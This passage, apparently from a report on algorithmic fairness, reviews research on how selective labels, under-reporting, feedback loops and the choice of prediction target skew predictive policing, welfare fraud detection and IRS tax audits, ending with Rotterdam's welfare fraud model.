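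Kallus and Zhou tested this on New York City's stop-and-frisk records, training a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon. Among people the police had stopped, the adjusted model targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that in the city's population it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

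The police have no records of people they didn't stop, so these estimates rely on reweighting. Kallus and Zhou gave a stop more weight if people of that race and precinct were rarer among the stops than among the city's residents. This assumes, implausibly, that the people stopped resemble others of their race and precinct in every other recorded respect, including the reasons for suspicion that officers noted. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many innocent New Yorkers such a model would target, but they show that a difference in geography is enough to undo a fairness adjustment.

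### The urn model of feedback loops

The analysis so far covers a single round of training. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when a system's choices keep producing its data. It models a police force with one officer and two areas as an urn of red and black balls, where each ball stands for a recorded crime.

Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols area A if it was red or area B if it was black. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The more balls an area has in the urn, the more often the officer goes there and the more balls the officer can add. Ensign and colleagues consider the system successful if each area's share of the patrols ends up equal to its share of the crime.

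#### Equal crime rates

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles in the long run at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

A long history makes the outcome more predictable but not more accurate. Suppose the urn starts with the 50 cases from A and 150 from B in the welfare example. B's long-run share will average 75%, the same as its starting share, so on average the loop neither worsens nor corrects the initial skew. In any single run, B's share will probably end up between 69% and 81%, even though the true rates are equal.

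#### Unequal crime rates

Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the system will eventually send the officer only to B. A fair split would give B about 52% of the patrols. When the urn is half red and half black, the next ball added is black with a probability of 11/21, or 52.4%, so B's share tends to rise. When B's share is 90%, the probability is 90.8%. The probability is higher than B's current share for every mix of the two colors, so B's share tends to keep rising toward 100%.

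Reaching that extreme can take a very long time, however. The number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls to the power of 10/11. Starting with 100 of each, B would reach two-thirds of the urn only after about 300,000 recorded crimes. One officer making one patrol a day would need thousands of years to record that many. The loop matters in practice when the rates differ more or when the system discards old data. Both were true in Ensign and colleagues' simulations of Oakland, which reached the extreme within 1,000 days.

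The result also depends on the system counting only crimes, so that patrols that find nothing do not change the urn. The urn therefore resembles a model trained on everyone. If the police logged every patrol and divided crimes by patrols, they would learn the rates of 10% and 11% as long as they kept visiting both areas. A welfare agency can likewise avoid this particular loop by recording checks that find nothing.

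#### Reports from residents and the proposed correction

Police also learn of crimes from residents' reports, which do not depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn and find that they weaken the loop without removing it. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, so B should get 67% of the patrols. B ends up with all the patrols if only discovered crimes count, and with 73% by their formula if discovered and reported crimes count equally.

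The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. If 90% of patrols go to A, this discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B, which cancels out the effect of the uneven patrols. The chance of adding a ball for each area is then proportional to its crime rate, so the urn converges to each area's true share of crime. An agency could instead keep all the records and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

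The correction requires the police to know how likely they were to visit each area, which is easy to calculate in the urn model but harder when officers follow hunches. It also assumes that patrols discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and say that the correction might not work without this assumption.

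### Fuller files on people who use public services

A person's record can be missing information that a model uses to make its prediction, as well as the label. US agencies often hold medical claims for people with public insurance, such as Medicaid, but not for people with private insurance. Virginia Eubanks argued that a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County unfairly targeted low-income families because its data came only from families that used public services. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) examines when this criticism is right.

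The files usually do not show that anything is missing. A privately insured mother who had three episodes of mental health treatment has a zero in the file, the same as a mother who had none.

Suppose a family's true risk is 10 points plus 2 for each episode of treatment. Half the families are publicly insured and half privately, and both groups average one episode per family, with a variance of one. The files are complete for the publicly insured but show zero episodes for a random half of the privately insured. A standard linear regression gives 10.8 points plus 1.6 per recorded episode. Each episode counts for less than it should because some of the families with zero recorded episodes are high-risk.

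True risk averages 12 points in both groups, but the model's scores average 12.4 for publicly insured families and 11.6 for privately insured families. If the agency selects families with at least 15 points, it will select every publicly insured family with three episodes but only half of the privately insured families with the same history.

#### The theorems

Akpinar and colleagues prove that the weight on the under-reported feature always shrinks towards zero in this kind of model, and shrinks further as more of its values go missing. Any features correlated with it take over some of its role, so their weights change too.

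The group that the agency over-selects depends on how the missing feature affects the spread of the predictions. Knowing more about people usually spreads their scores out, so the scores of people with missing data cluster around the average and rarely cross a high threshold. The agency then under-selects that group and over-selects the group with full files, as Eubanks argued.

The opposite can happen if the missing feature normally offsets the others. Suppose two kinds of medical visit both indicate high risk, but people who make many of one kind make few of the other. Deleting one kind from the data removes this offset and can push more people to the extremes. Akpinar and colleagues give an exact condition for this reversal and consider it uncommon in practice.

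These proofs hold only under strong assumptions. The outcome must be an exact linear function of the features, only one feature can be under-reported, and values must go missing at random within each group. The results on selection also require the features to be jointly normal. The most doubtful assumption is that the true features have the same distribution in both groups, since people who rely on public services may well differ from others in ways that affect risk.

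#### Results on data

The experiments relax the assumption that the groups are alike. In records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, Akpinar and colleagues deleted some of the prior convictions of defendants who were not African American. The model selected fewer of these defendants as high-risk, and the gap grew with the number of deletions. The researchers had replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that fitted a linear model, so the results show what missing data can do under realistic correlations but not how COMPAS behaves.

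Akpinar and colleagues' other test used real outcomes for 39,365 births in a US county. The model predicted which children would enter foster care within three years. When they set the behavioural health data of all families outside Medicaid to zero, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The real effect of missing data could be larger, because the original files used for comparison were themselves incomplete. The test did not measure whether selection harms families, and the county programme on which it was based uses its scores to offer voluntary support.

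Leaving out the behavioural health data reversed the gap between Medicaid and other families rather than closing it. When the overall selection rate was below about 7%, it also led the model to select considerably more Black families. In the COMPAS experiments, even a model with the right weights made the disparity worse, because it relied more heavily on a feature that was still missing for many people at the time of prediction. Akpinar and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts both the training and the values that the model fills in, reduced the disparity in those experiments, but it requires knowing or estimating how often the data are missing.

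*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a more optimistic account of skewed features, such as arrest counts inflated for people the police watch closely. If the labels are accurate, a model that knows each person's group can learn how strongly an arrest predicts the label in that group. But Akpinar and colleagues' models did not use group membership. More importantly, an agency that chooses whom to check rarely has accurate labels for everyone.

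### Why hit rates do not settle whether selection was fair

An agency accused of investigating one group too much might defend itself by citing its hit rates. If its investigators find fraud equally often in both groups, they seem to apply the same standard to each. The economist Gary Becker introduced this reasoning, known as the outcome test, in 1957.

The alternative is a benchmark test, which compares how often officials select people from each group after adjusting for relevant differences. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that researchers who use this test generally assume they have data on every relevant difference. Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which banks refused loans in certain neighbourhoods. An analysis that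 adjusted for neighbourhood would show no discrimination, because the banks discriminated by neighbourhood. Adjusting for neighbourhood would also hide the skew in SyRI.

The outcome test avoids these choices, but Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that hit rates are an unreliable measure of whether an agency applies the same standard to each group. The standard is how suspicious someone must be before the agency checks them, but the hit rate is an average over everyone it checks, including people far above that threshold.

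Suppose an agency checks everyone whose risk of fraud is at least 10%. In group A, it checks 900 people with a 10% risk and 100 with a 50% risk. In group B, it checks 500 people at each level. It finds 140 cases of fraud in A, a hit rate of 14%, and 300 in B, a hit rate of 30%. The agency applies the same threshold to both groups, but the difference in hit rates makes it look as if it checks A on weaker evidence.

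Equal hit rates can also hide a double standard. Suppose the agency checks members of A if their risk is at least 10%, but members of B only if it is at least 20%. If half of the people it checks in A have a risk of 10% and the other half have a risk of 50%, while everyone it checks in B has a risk of 30%, the hit rate is 30% in both groups. Yet a member of B with a risk of 15% would not be checked, although a member of A with the same risk would be.

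Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a threshold test, which estimates both each group's distribution of risk and the threshold that officials apply to that group. They used it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and concluded that the outcome test can give misleading results in practice as well as in theory. But the threshold test must assume a general shape for the distribution of risk, because many combinations of thresholds and distributions would produce the same search and hit rates.

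Unequal hit rates are still worth investigating. In the welfare example with tip-offs, an analyst who saw hit rates of 20% in A and 5% in B would correctly infer that the agency checks B on weaker evidence, since it checks B on none. But even a perfect test would show only whether the agency applied the same standard to both groups, and a single standard can still put most investigations on one group.

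### Few problems or few reports

In crowd-sourced city data, the reporting rate is the unknown factor in the identity. If one district has 100 potholes and residents report 80% of them, while another has 400 and residents report 20%, the city receives reports of 80 potholes from each.

Waiting for more data doesn't help separate how often problems occur from how often residents report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) models problems as appearing at random at some average rate, with residents reporting each one at another rate until the city deals with it. The number of distinct problems the city hears about depends only on the rate at which problems appear multiplied by the chance that someone reports a problem in time. If that rate doubles and that chance halves, the data look the same. The paper proves that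 the two can't be separated from these data alone without repeat reports of the same problem, so its method for New York and Chicago uses the repeats.

The pattern of reports over time can help reveal under-reporting if one case causes others. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) studies epidemics, in which many cases one week are usually followed by many the next. Missing cases weaken this correlation, so under-reported data have different statistical properties from complete data with similar counts. An analyst who ignores the gaps will underestimate how fast the disease spreads. This method doesn't work for potholes that appear independently of one another, because a random selection of independent events looks just like a smaller number of independent events.

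An analyst who doesn't know how often each group reports harm has to make an assumption about it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out what a group's share of complaints then implies about how often a system, such as a loan algorithm, harms its members. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the system's users but 17.5% of those who complain, which is 1.75 times its share of users. If its members file at most 25% more complaints per case of harm than the average user, they are harmed at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. This holds without knowing anyone's exact reporting rate, and even if some complaints are false, as long as the 25% limit covers them.

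The limit has to come from outside the complaints data, and it helps only with groups that complain a lot. To conclude that a quiet district has few potholes, a city would need to know that residents there report at or above some minimum rate. The district in the earlier example had 10% of the residents, 15% of the potholes and 5% of the reports. A city that assumed equal reporting would conclude that the district had half the average number of potholes per resident, when it actually had one and a half times the average.

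## Simulations and experiments that change the data or the target

An agency's records rarely show what they would have contained without a skew, so researchers can create the skew themselves. In a simulation, they can change how many victims report a crime, or how many women a training set contains, while keeping everything else the same.

### Drug policing in Oakland

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the Oakland police's records of drug crimes through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm uses the places and times of past crimes to forecast where crime will occur. For comparison with the police records, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey and demographic data.

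The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods with many Black and Hispanic residents. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes the study as showing how such software may amplify existing biases in criminal justice.

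A weakness of the comparison is that the survey measures drug use, while police records also cover dealing, which may be concentrated in fewer places. Some of the gap between the two maps could therefore exist because the police were looking for dealing as well as use. PredPol also objected that it did not use drug offences or arrests in its predictions, and other vendors said they relied on crimes that victims had reported.

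Lum and Isaac had already considered that residents' reports might be skewed too. In a passage of their article in the AI Incident Database, they note that residents report many of the crimes in police databases, so a major source of bias "may actually be community-driven rather than police-driven".

### Unequal crime reporting in Bogotá

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested this possibility with a simulation of Bogotá. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police, and few cities publish such figures by district. In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

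The researchers used these rates to generate six years of artificial crimes, then made a second version with only the reported ones. They divided the city into one-kilometre squares and trained a model similar to PredPol's on each version. Every day, each model picked the 50 squares with the most predicted crime, about 6% of the city, as hot spots for the police to patrol.

The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes predicted about 20% of the true number in Usaquén, where victims reported only 13% of crimes, and 126% in Kennedy, where they reported 28%. On average, a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before this model would select it.

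The simulation showed no pattern of poor districts losing out. Usaquén is among the wealthiest districts in Bogotá, while the districts that received too many patrols were mostly middle or working class. Whether more patrols are a burden or a benefit is a separate question, and residents may differ on it, since someone in Usaquén may want more police while someone in Kennedy may want fewer.

#### Why dividing by the reporting rate was not enough

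If the police know that victims in a district report 20% of crimes, they could multiply the predictions there by five. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, the number of predicted hot spots in most districts came close to the true number, but the predicted hot spots were often in the wrong squares.

Suppose two squares in the district each have ten crimes, and by chance the police hear of four in one and none in the other. Multiplying the reported crimes by five gives an estimate of 20 for the first square and zero for the second. The district's total is right, but the first square gets too many patrols and the second gets none. Correcting this would require a separate survey in each of several hundred small areas to estimate its reporting rate. Surveys also usually ask where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

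The simulation favored the model, because the researchers generated the crimes with the same kind of model they used for prediction. A simpler method based on moving averages produced similar skews, so the result does not depend on PredPol's approach. The figures for particular districts are less reliable. With 10,000 respondents spread over 19 districts, a typical district would have only about 25 to 95 victims in the survey, too few to estimate its reporting rate precisely.

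A newer simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), uses real crime records from Baltimore. It treats the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and assumes that residents everywhere report the same fraction of them. It is therefore a poor check on the Bogotá result, which came entirely from differences in reporting between districts.

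### A group's share of the training data

The policing studies changed which events entered the records. Other experiments tested representation bias directly by changing how many people from each group were in the training data.

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) varied one group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% while keeping the set's size fixed. They used five datasets with two groups each. One contained pictures of animals and vehicles, and the model had to tell whether each one showed something that moved by air or by land. The others covered skin lesions in older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, online students with more or less education, and the incomes of men and women.

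Each group's error changed considerably with its share of the data, but the overall error was often nearly flat over a wide middle range. A developer could therefore often improve one group's results without raising the overall error much. At the extremes, the overall error rose sharply. This happened when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures, and when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images.

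#### Share and absolute number

To separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of the total amount of data, Rolf and colleagues fitted the following formula:

group's error = a × (examples from the group)^(−p) + b × (all examples)^(−q) + c.

The first term is error that only examples from the group can reduce, the second is error that examples from any group can reduce, and c is the error that remains however much data the developers collect. The group's share of the data matters because, when the total is fixed, it determines how many examples the group has.

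If a, p and q are the same for every group, the formula implies that developers should over-represent small groups even if they care only about the average error across the population. This is because the first examples from a group reduce its error more than later ones, which outweighs the group's small contribution to the average. Each group's best share of the training data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p+1). For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this gives 25% of the training data if p is 1, and about 19% if p is 0.5.

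The fitted exponents differed greatly. They imply that doubling the number of animal pictures would cut the first term for animals by about 28%, while doubling the number of women in the income data would cut the first term for women by about 1%. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the values literally, because quite different values can fit the same results. When they used samples of 2,500 reviews per genre to plan a new set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on the sample.

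They also tested whether developers could keep a skewed dataset and give more weight to the smaller group. The extra weight helped most when the group was tiny, but it helped less than collecting a better mix would have. It made little difference on the student and income data, and it made predictions of book ratings worse.

#### An experiment that found little effect

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, crime and credit, and two medical image datasets. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's examples from each training set, then tested the model on unaltered data.

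The researchers mainly measured the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive. In the income data, which record who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with all the women included and 0.09 with 80% of them removed, and it reached 0.21 only when all of them were removed. In a set of chest X-rays, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06. For race in three other datasets, it hardly changed, even with the whole group removed.

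Wrong labels did much more damage. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20% of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap rose to 0.21, as much as when they removed all women from the data. In the X-rays, relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.48. The effect was smaller when the other features revealed less about a person's group, because the model then had more difficulty learning to treat the groups differently. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, however, even the most extreme relabelling made no significant difference.

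Developers of a fraud model introduce similar labeling errors when they assume that everyone the agency has not checked is honest.

#### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers measuring different things. Rolf and colleagues measured each group's error, while Ceccon and colleagues mainly measured the gap between groups. If errors rise for both groups, the gap can stay the same.

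The two studies also differ in design. Rolf and colleagues held the total number of examples fixed, so adding examples from one group meant removing as many from the other. Ceccon and colleagues removed examples only from the disadvantaged group. Where the same patterns hold in both groups, a model can learn about women's incomes from men's, so the remaining data make up for most of the loss. The second term of the formula in *Representation Matters* allows for this, and the formula's fitted values suggest that the number of women in the income data matters little. The two teams' results therefore largely agree on the one dataset they both used.

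The absolute size of a group explains some of the rest. Rolf and colleagues had 10,771 women in their income training data. Removing 80% of them still leaves more than 2,000, which may be enough for a simple model with a few columns of data, whereas the same cut to a group of 50 would leave only ten people.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) supports the view that the effect of a group's share of the training data depends on the group. Across three real-world datasets, accuracy rose with that share for some groups but did not respond for others. The paper tries to predict which groups will respond from how clearly the model's internal representation separates them. A theoretical paper, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), adds that for linear classifiers each group's accuracy changes continuously with the mix of training data, so there is no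 percentage at which a group suddenly becomes adequately represented. These results therefore give little support to a rule such as "at least 10% from every group."

These experiments test whether under-representation leads to worse predictions, and they show that it sometimes does. None of them addresses the burdens of data collection or people whom a system never records.

### Tax audits and the choice of target

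Developers' choice of what to predict can skew who gets checked, even when the data are representative and the labels are accurate. A 2023 survey of fairness research, reprinted by Black and Stoyanovich in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, found that researchers pay much less attention to earlier steps, such as formulating the problem, than to modelling. Two studies of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, show how much formulating the problem can matter.

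Both relied on randomly selected audits. The IRS chooses most returns for audit because they look suspicious, so its ordinary records have selective labels. But its National Research Program also audits a random sample of taxpayers, almost line by line, and covered nearly 72,000 returns for 2010 to 2014. Researchers can treat this sample as a small population in which everyone's unreported tax is known. They let a model choose whom to audit, then look up what those audits would have found and who would have been audited. However, even random audits miss some evasion, especially by people with very high incomes.

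#### Predicting whether someone owes tax, or how much

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examines how tax audits are distributed across income levels. In random audits, the highest earners were the most likely to have under-reported their tax, and they under-reported the largest amounts on average. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than everyone except people who earned nearly $1 million.

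The researchers trained some models to predict whether a taxpayer had under-reported by more than $200, and others to predict the amount. Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, about 1.1 million people a year. The table shows the results of using a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with each target. It also shows linear discriminant analysis, a simpler method close to the one the IRS has historically used, and a hypothetical "oracle" with everyone's true tax.

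| Model | Target | Under-reported tax found per year | Audits that find nothing substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest | How much | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |
| Oracle | How much | $29.4 billion | 0% |

When the random forest predicted whether people had under-reported, it selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes for audit, and nobody in the top fifth. When it predicted the amount instead, the audits shifted towards high earners and found more than three times as much tax.

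Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing $500, and another has a 40% chance of owing $50,000. A model that predicts whether someone owes tax ranks the first person higher, while a model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the expected sums are $475 and $20,000. Small errors by people with modest incomes were easier to predict with confidence, so a more accurate model of whether someone owed tax concentrated audits on them even more than the simpler method did.

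Predicting the amount of tax owed is worse for some people. When the random forest predicts the amount, about 260,000 people a year would go through an audit that finds nothing substantial, compared with about 40,000 when it predicts whether they owe tax. An agency that judged itself by the share of its audits that find something substantial would choose the model that recovers the least money.

Black and colleagues also tried standard fairness constraints. Training the random forest to catch under-reporters equally often at every income level cut the tax it found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, and the model still audited too few of the highest earners. Requiring audit rates never to fall as income rises cost only about $50 million, but changing the target brought the audits much closer to the oracle's.

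The budget can undo this improvement. Audits of high earners need skilled staff and often meetings in person, while the IRS audits many low earners by letter. An audit in the highest tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. The 1.1 million audits based on amounts would cost about $500 million, four times the researchers' estimate of the actual annual budget. When the researchers instead selected the audits with the best return per dollar within that budget, nearly all were of low earners, whichever target the model used.

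This cost is low partly because the IRS generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not answer its letter. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits in which up to 75% of taxpayers counted as non-compliant because they did not respond, did not respond adequately or never received the letter. A model trained on such outcomes would partly be predicting which taxpayers have trouble receiving or answering official mail.

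#### Estimating audit rates by race

The second study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), concerned race, which the IRS does not record. It analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits for 2014. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI (2023), a 2021 executive order requiring agencies to assess racial equity led the Treasury to give researchers access to anonymised tax data. The study first circulated in 2023 and was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

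The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, and calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method weights each return by this probability, so a taxpayer with a 70% chance of being Black counts 70% towards the Black audit rate. It tends to understate the gap because a return can count partly towards both groups. The second method fits a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities and compares its values at 0% and 100%. It tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods may also be related to audits through income. Voter records from North Carolina, which include self-reported race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits.

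The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The researchers found similar gaps in other years between 2010 and 2018. They also cite a 2024 working paper by Derby and colleagues that independently found a gap among residents of certain subsidised apartments across the country.

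#### The Earned Income Tax Credit

A possible explanation was that Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to working people with low or moderate incomes, more often. In 2014 the credit was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children, and the IRS audited people who claimed it more than four times as often as other taxpayers.

Even among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others, so changing the reference population from taxpayers to claimants barely reduces the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the overall gap to different audit rates among claimants, and about 20% to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often. Other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap attribute between 32% and 83% of it to different audit rates among claimants, so the exact share should not be given much weight.

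In about two-thirds of EITC audits, the IRS withholds the refund until the audit ends, which can be a considerable burden. The racial gap in audit rates was particularly large among unmarried men who claimed dependents. The rate for Black men was more than four percentage points higher than for other men in that group.

The selection was largely automated and did not use race, so Elzayn and colleagues examined the algorithm's target. According to public documents, the main programme for auditing EITC claimants searches for people who do not qualify for refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The researchers compared this target with total under-reported tax, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45% and changing only the selection rule.

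| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total under-reporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total under-reporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Audits selected under the two targets find different mistakes. To claim a child, a taxpayer must generally live with the child for more than half the year and be related to the child in one of several specified ways. Audits found errors about dependents on roughly 27% of returns from Black claimants and 16% of those from other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that differences in marriage rates may contribute to this gap, since an unmarried person who lives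 with a partner often cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child.

The largest total sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black. Because the credit is capped, an algorithm that counts only overclaimed credits gives little weight to the rest of the tax they owe.

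The predictions also widened the gap. With the credit target, perfect knowledge would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the predictive model produced one of about 1.75. The available data, such as custody records, may predict eligibility less well for Black families.

Predicting total under-reporting would also have found more tax per audit, about $10,200 on average compared with $6,000. But 93% of the selected returns would have substantial business income, up from 3%, and auditing such a return costs about $370, compared with $23 for other returns. The IRS would need a much larger budget or have to audit fewer claimants.

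The amount-based rules select other claimants for audit at two to four times the rate of Black claimants, which is not automatically fair either. One could defend the disparity as reflecting the money owed, but an agency that wanted equal audit rates would have to look for another target.

#### What the IRS has changed

In May 2023 Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings also suggested it audited Black taxpayers disproportionately. That September he announced that the IRS would greatly reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits, and would change how it selected EITC returns.

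The estimates by Elzayn and colleagues end with returns for 2018, so they cannot show whether these changes worked. If the IRS halved its audits of EITC claimants but kept the same target, the gap between Black and other claimants would halve in percentage points, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited. To change that ratio, the IRS would have to change how it selects returns.

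### Where simulations and real agencies differ

The random audits made the tax studies unusually realistic, but the researchers still had to build their own versions of the IRS's models. For income, their linear discriminant analysis selected more people as incomes rose, whereas the IRS's real audits spiked among the poorest. This suggests that other rules or priorities led to the spike. For race, the model that predicted overclaimed credits very closely matched the real audit rates. The choice of target is therefore a convincing explanation for those rates, though a different combination of rules could have produced the same figures.

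Simulations also tend to assume that people won't change their behavior. If the IRS moved its audits to business income, some owners would report more of it and others would hide it better. The tax identified in simulated audits can differ from the amount the IRS would collect, because taxpayers can appeal or fail to pay.

The Bogotá and Baltimore policing simulations both leave out deterrence, which could reverse their results. If patrols deter crime, a patrolled area would produce fewer reports, and the model would send officers elsewhere. The Baltimore paper also assumes that the number of officers alone determines how much crime they detect, although officers who have been told to expect crime may search harder.

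Field trials can measure such reactions. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports an experiment in Pittsburgh in which police patrolled predicted hot spots. According to Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in about 20,000 patrols, so a feedback loop that depends on new arrests would have had almost no new data. An earlier trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that predictions reduced crime, so Pittsburgh's result may not hold elsewhere.

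The Pittsburgh police were looking for serious violence, which residents are likely to report whether or not an officer is nearby. Drug offences, like those in the Oakland simulation, are discovered mostly when police look for them. Whether an agency's checks shape its own records therefore depends on what it is checking for. Welfare fraud is probably closer to drug offences, because neighbours rarely see it and claimants do not report it.

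## Inside Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model itself and ran people's records through it. Outside researchers usually have to build an imitation of such a system, as in the studies of the IRS.

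Journalists sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code, and it released the trained model when it faced possible court action. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of the data in a web file. The file's source code contained the individual records, without names or postcodes, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident.

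The journalists never received the outcomes of the investigations, which limits what they can conclude from their tests. They chose Rotterdam for its openness and did not consider its system especially novel, so the case illustrates possible problems without establishing how common they are.

### From 315 inputs to a list of people

The model learned from data on 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". It was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests, such as whether the person was a woman, to produce a number. The model combined these numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

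In a model like this, the effect of one attribute depends on the rest of the person's file. For example, a decision tree might use information about children to score women and Dutch language skills to score men. No single number gives the effect of being a woman, so the journalists had to run the model to find out.

The 315 inputs included age, gender, district, health problems, the length of a person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. They did not include ethnicity or place of birth. The city ranked everyone by score and invited those at the top for an interview, except people it had recently investigated. The journalists treated the top 10% as high risk, although the city typically investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest scorers a year.

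Some of these investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address, while others included home visits. Pepita Ceelie, whom the model selected in 2021, had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. According to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a reprint of a WIRED article, the case took more than five months to close, and the investigators found no wrongdoing.

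### How the city chose its past cases

Rotterdam investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and the model flagged at most a third of them. The city chose others at random, after anonymous tips, or by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood. It retrained the model every year on the results of these investigations, including those of people the model had flagged, which could create a feedback loop.

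About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of people the city checked at random. If this difference were the same for every group, the scores would be too high but the ranking might still be sound. It matters much more if groups entered the data in different ways. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of a city that finds women mostly through tips, which may uncover violations more often than other checks. Rotterdam declined to give details of how it had selected people, so outsiders cannot tell which groups were affected by this problem, known as selective labels.

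Young people were almost absent from the data. About 7% of the city's welfare recipients were under 27, so a representative sample would have included about 880 of them, but there were only 52. Yet age was the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next one, and younger people got higher scores.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), another reprint from WIRED, attributes the model's higher risk scores for young people to this tiny sample. That is probably only part of the explanation. The journalists tested ages at ten-year intervals and found that scores kept falling with age, so the model could have learned the pattern from thousands of older people and extended it to the young. Fifty-two cases are too few to show whether the pattern holds for them.

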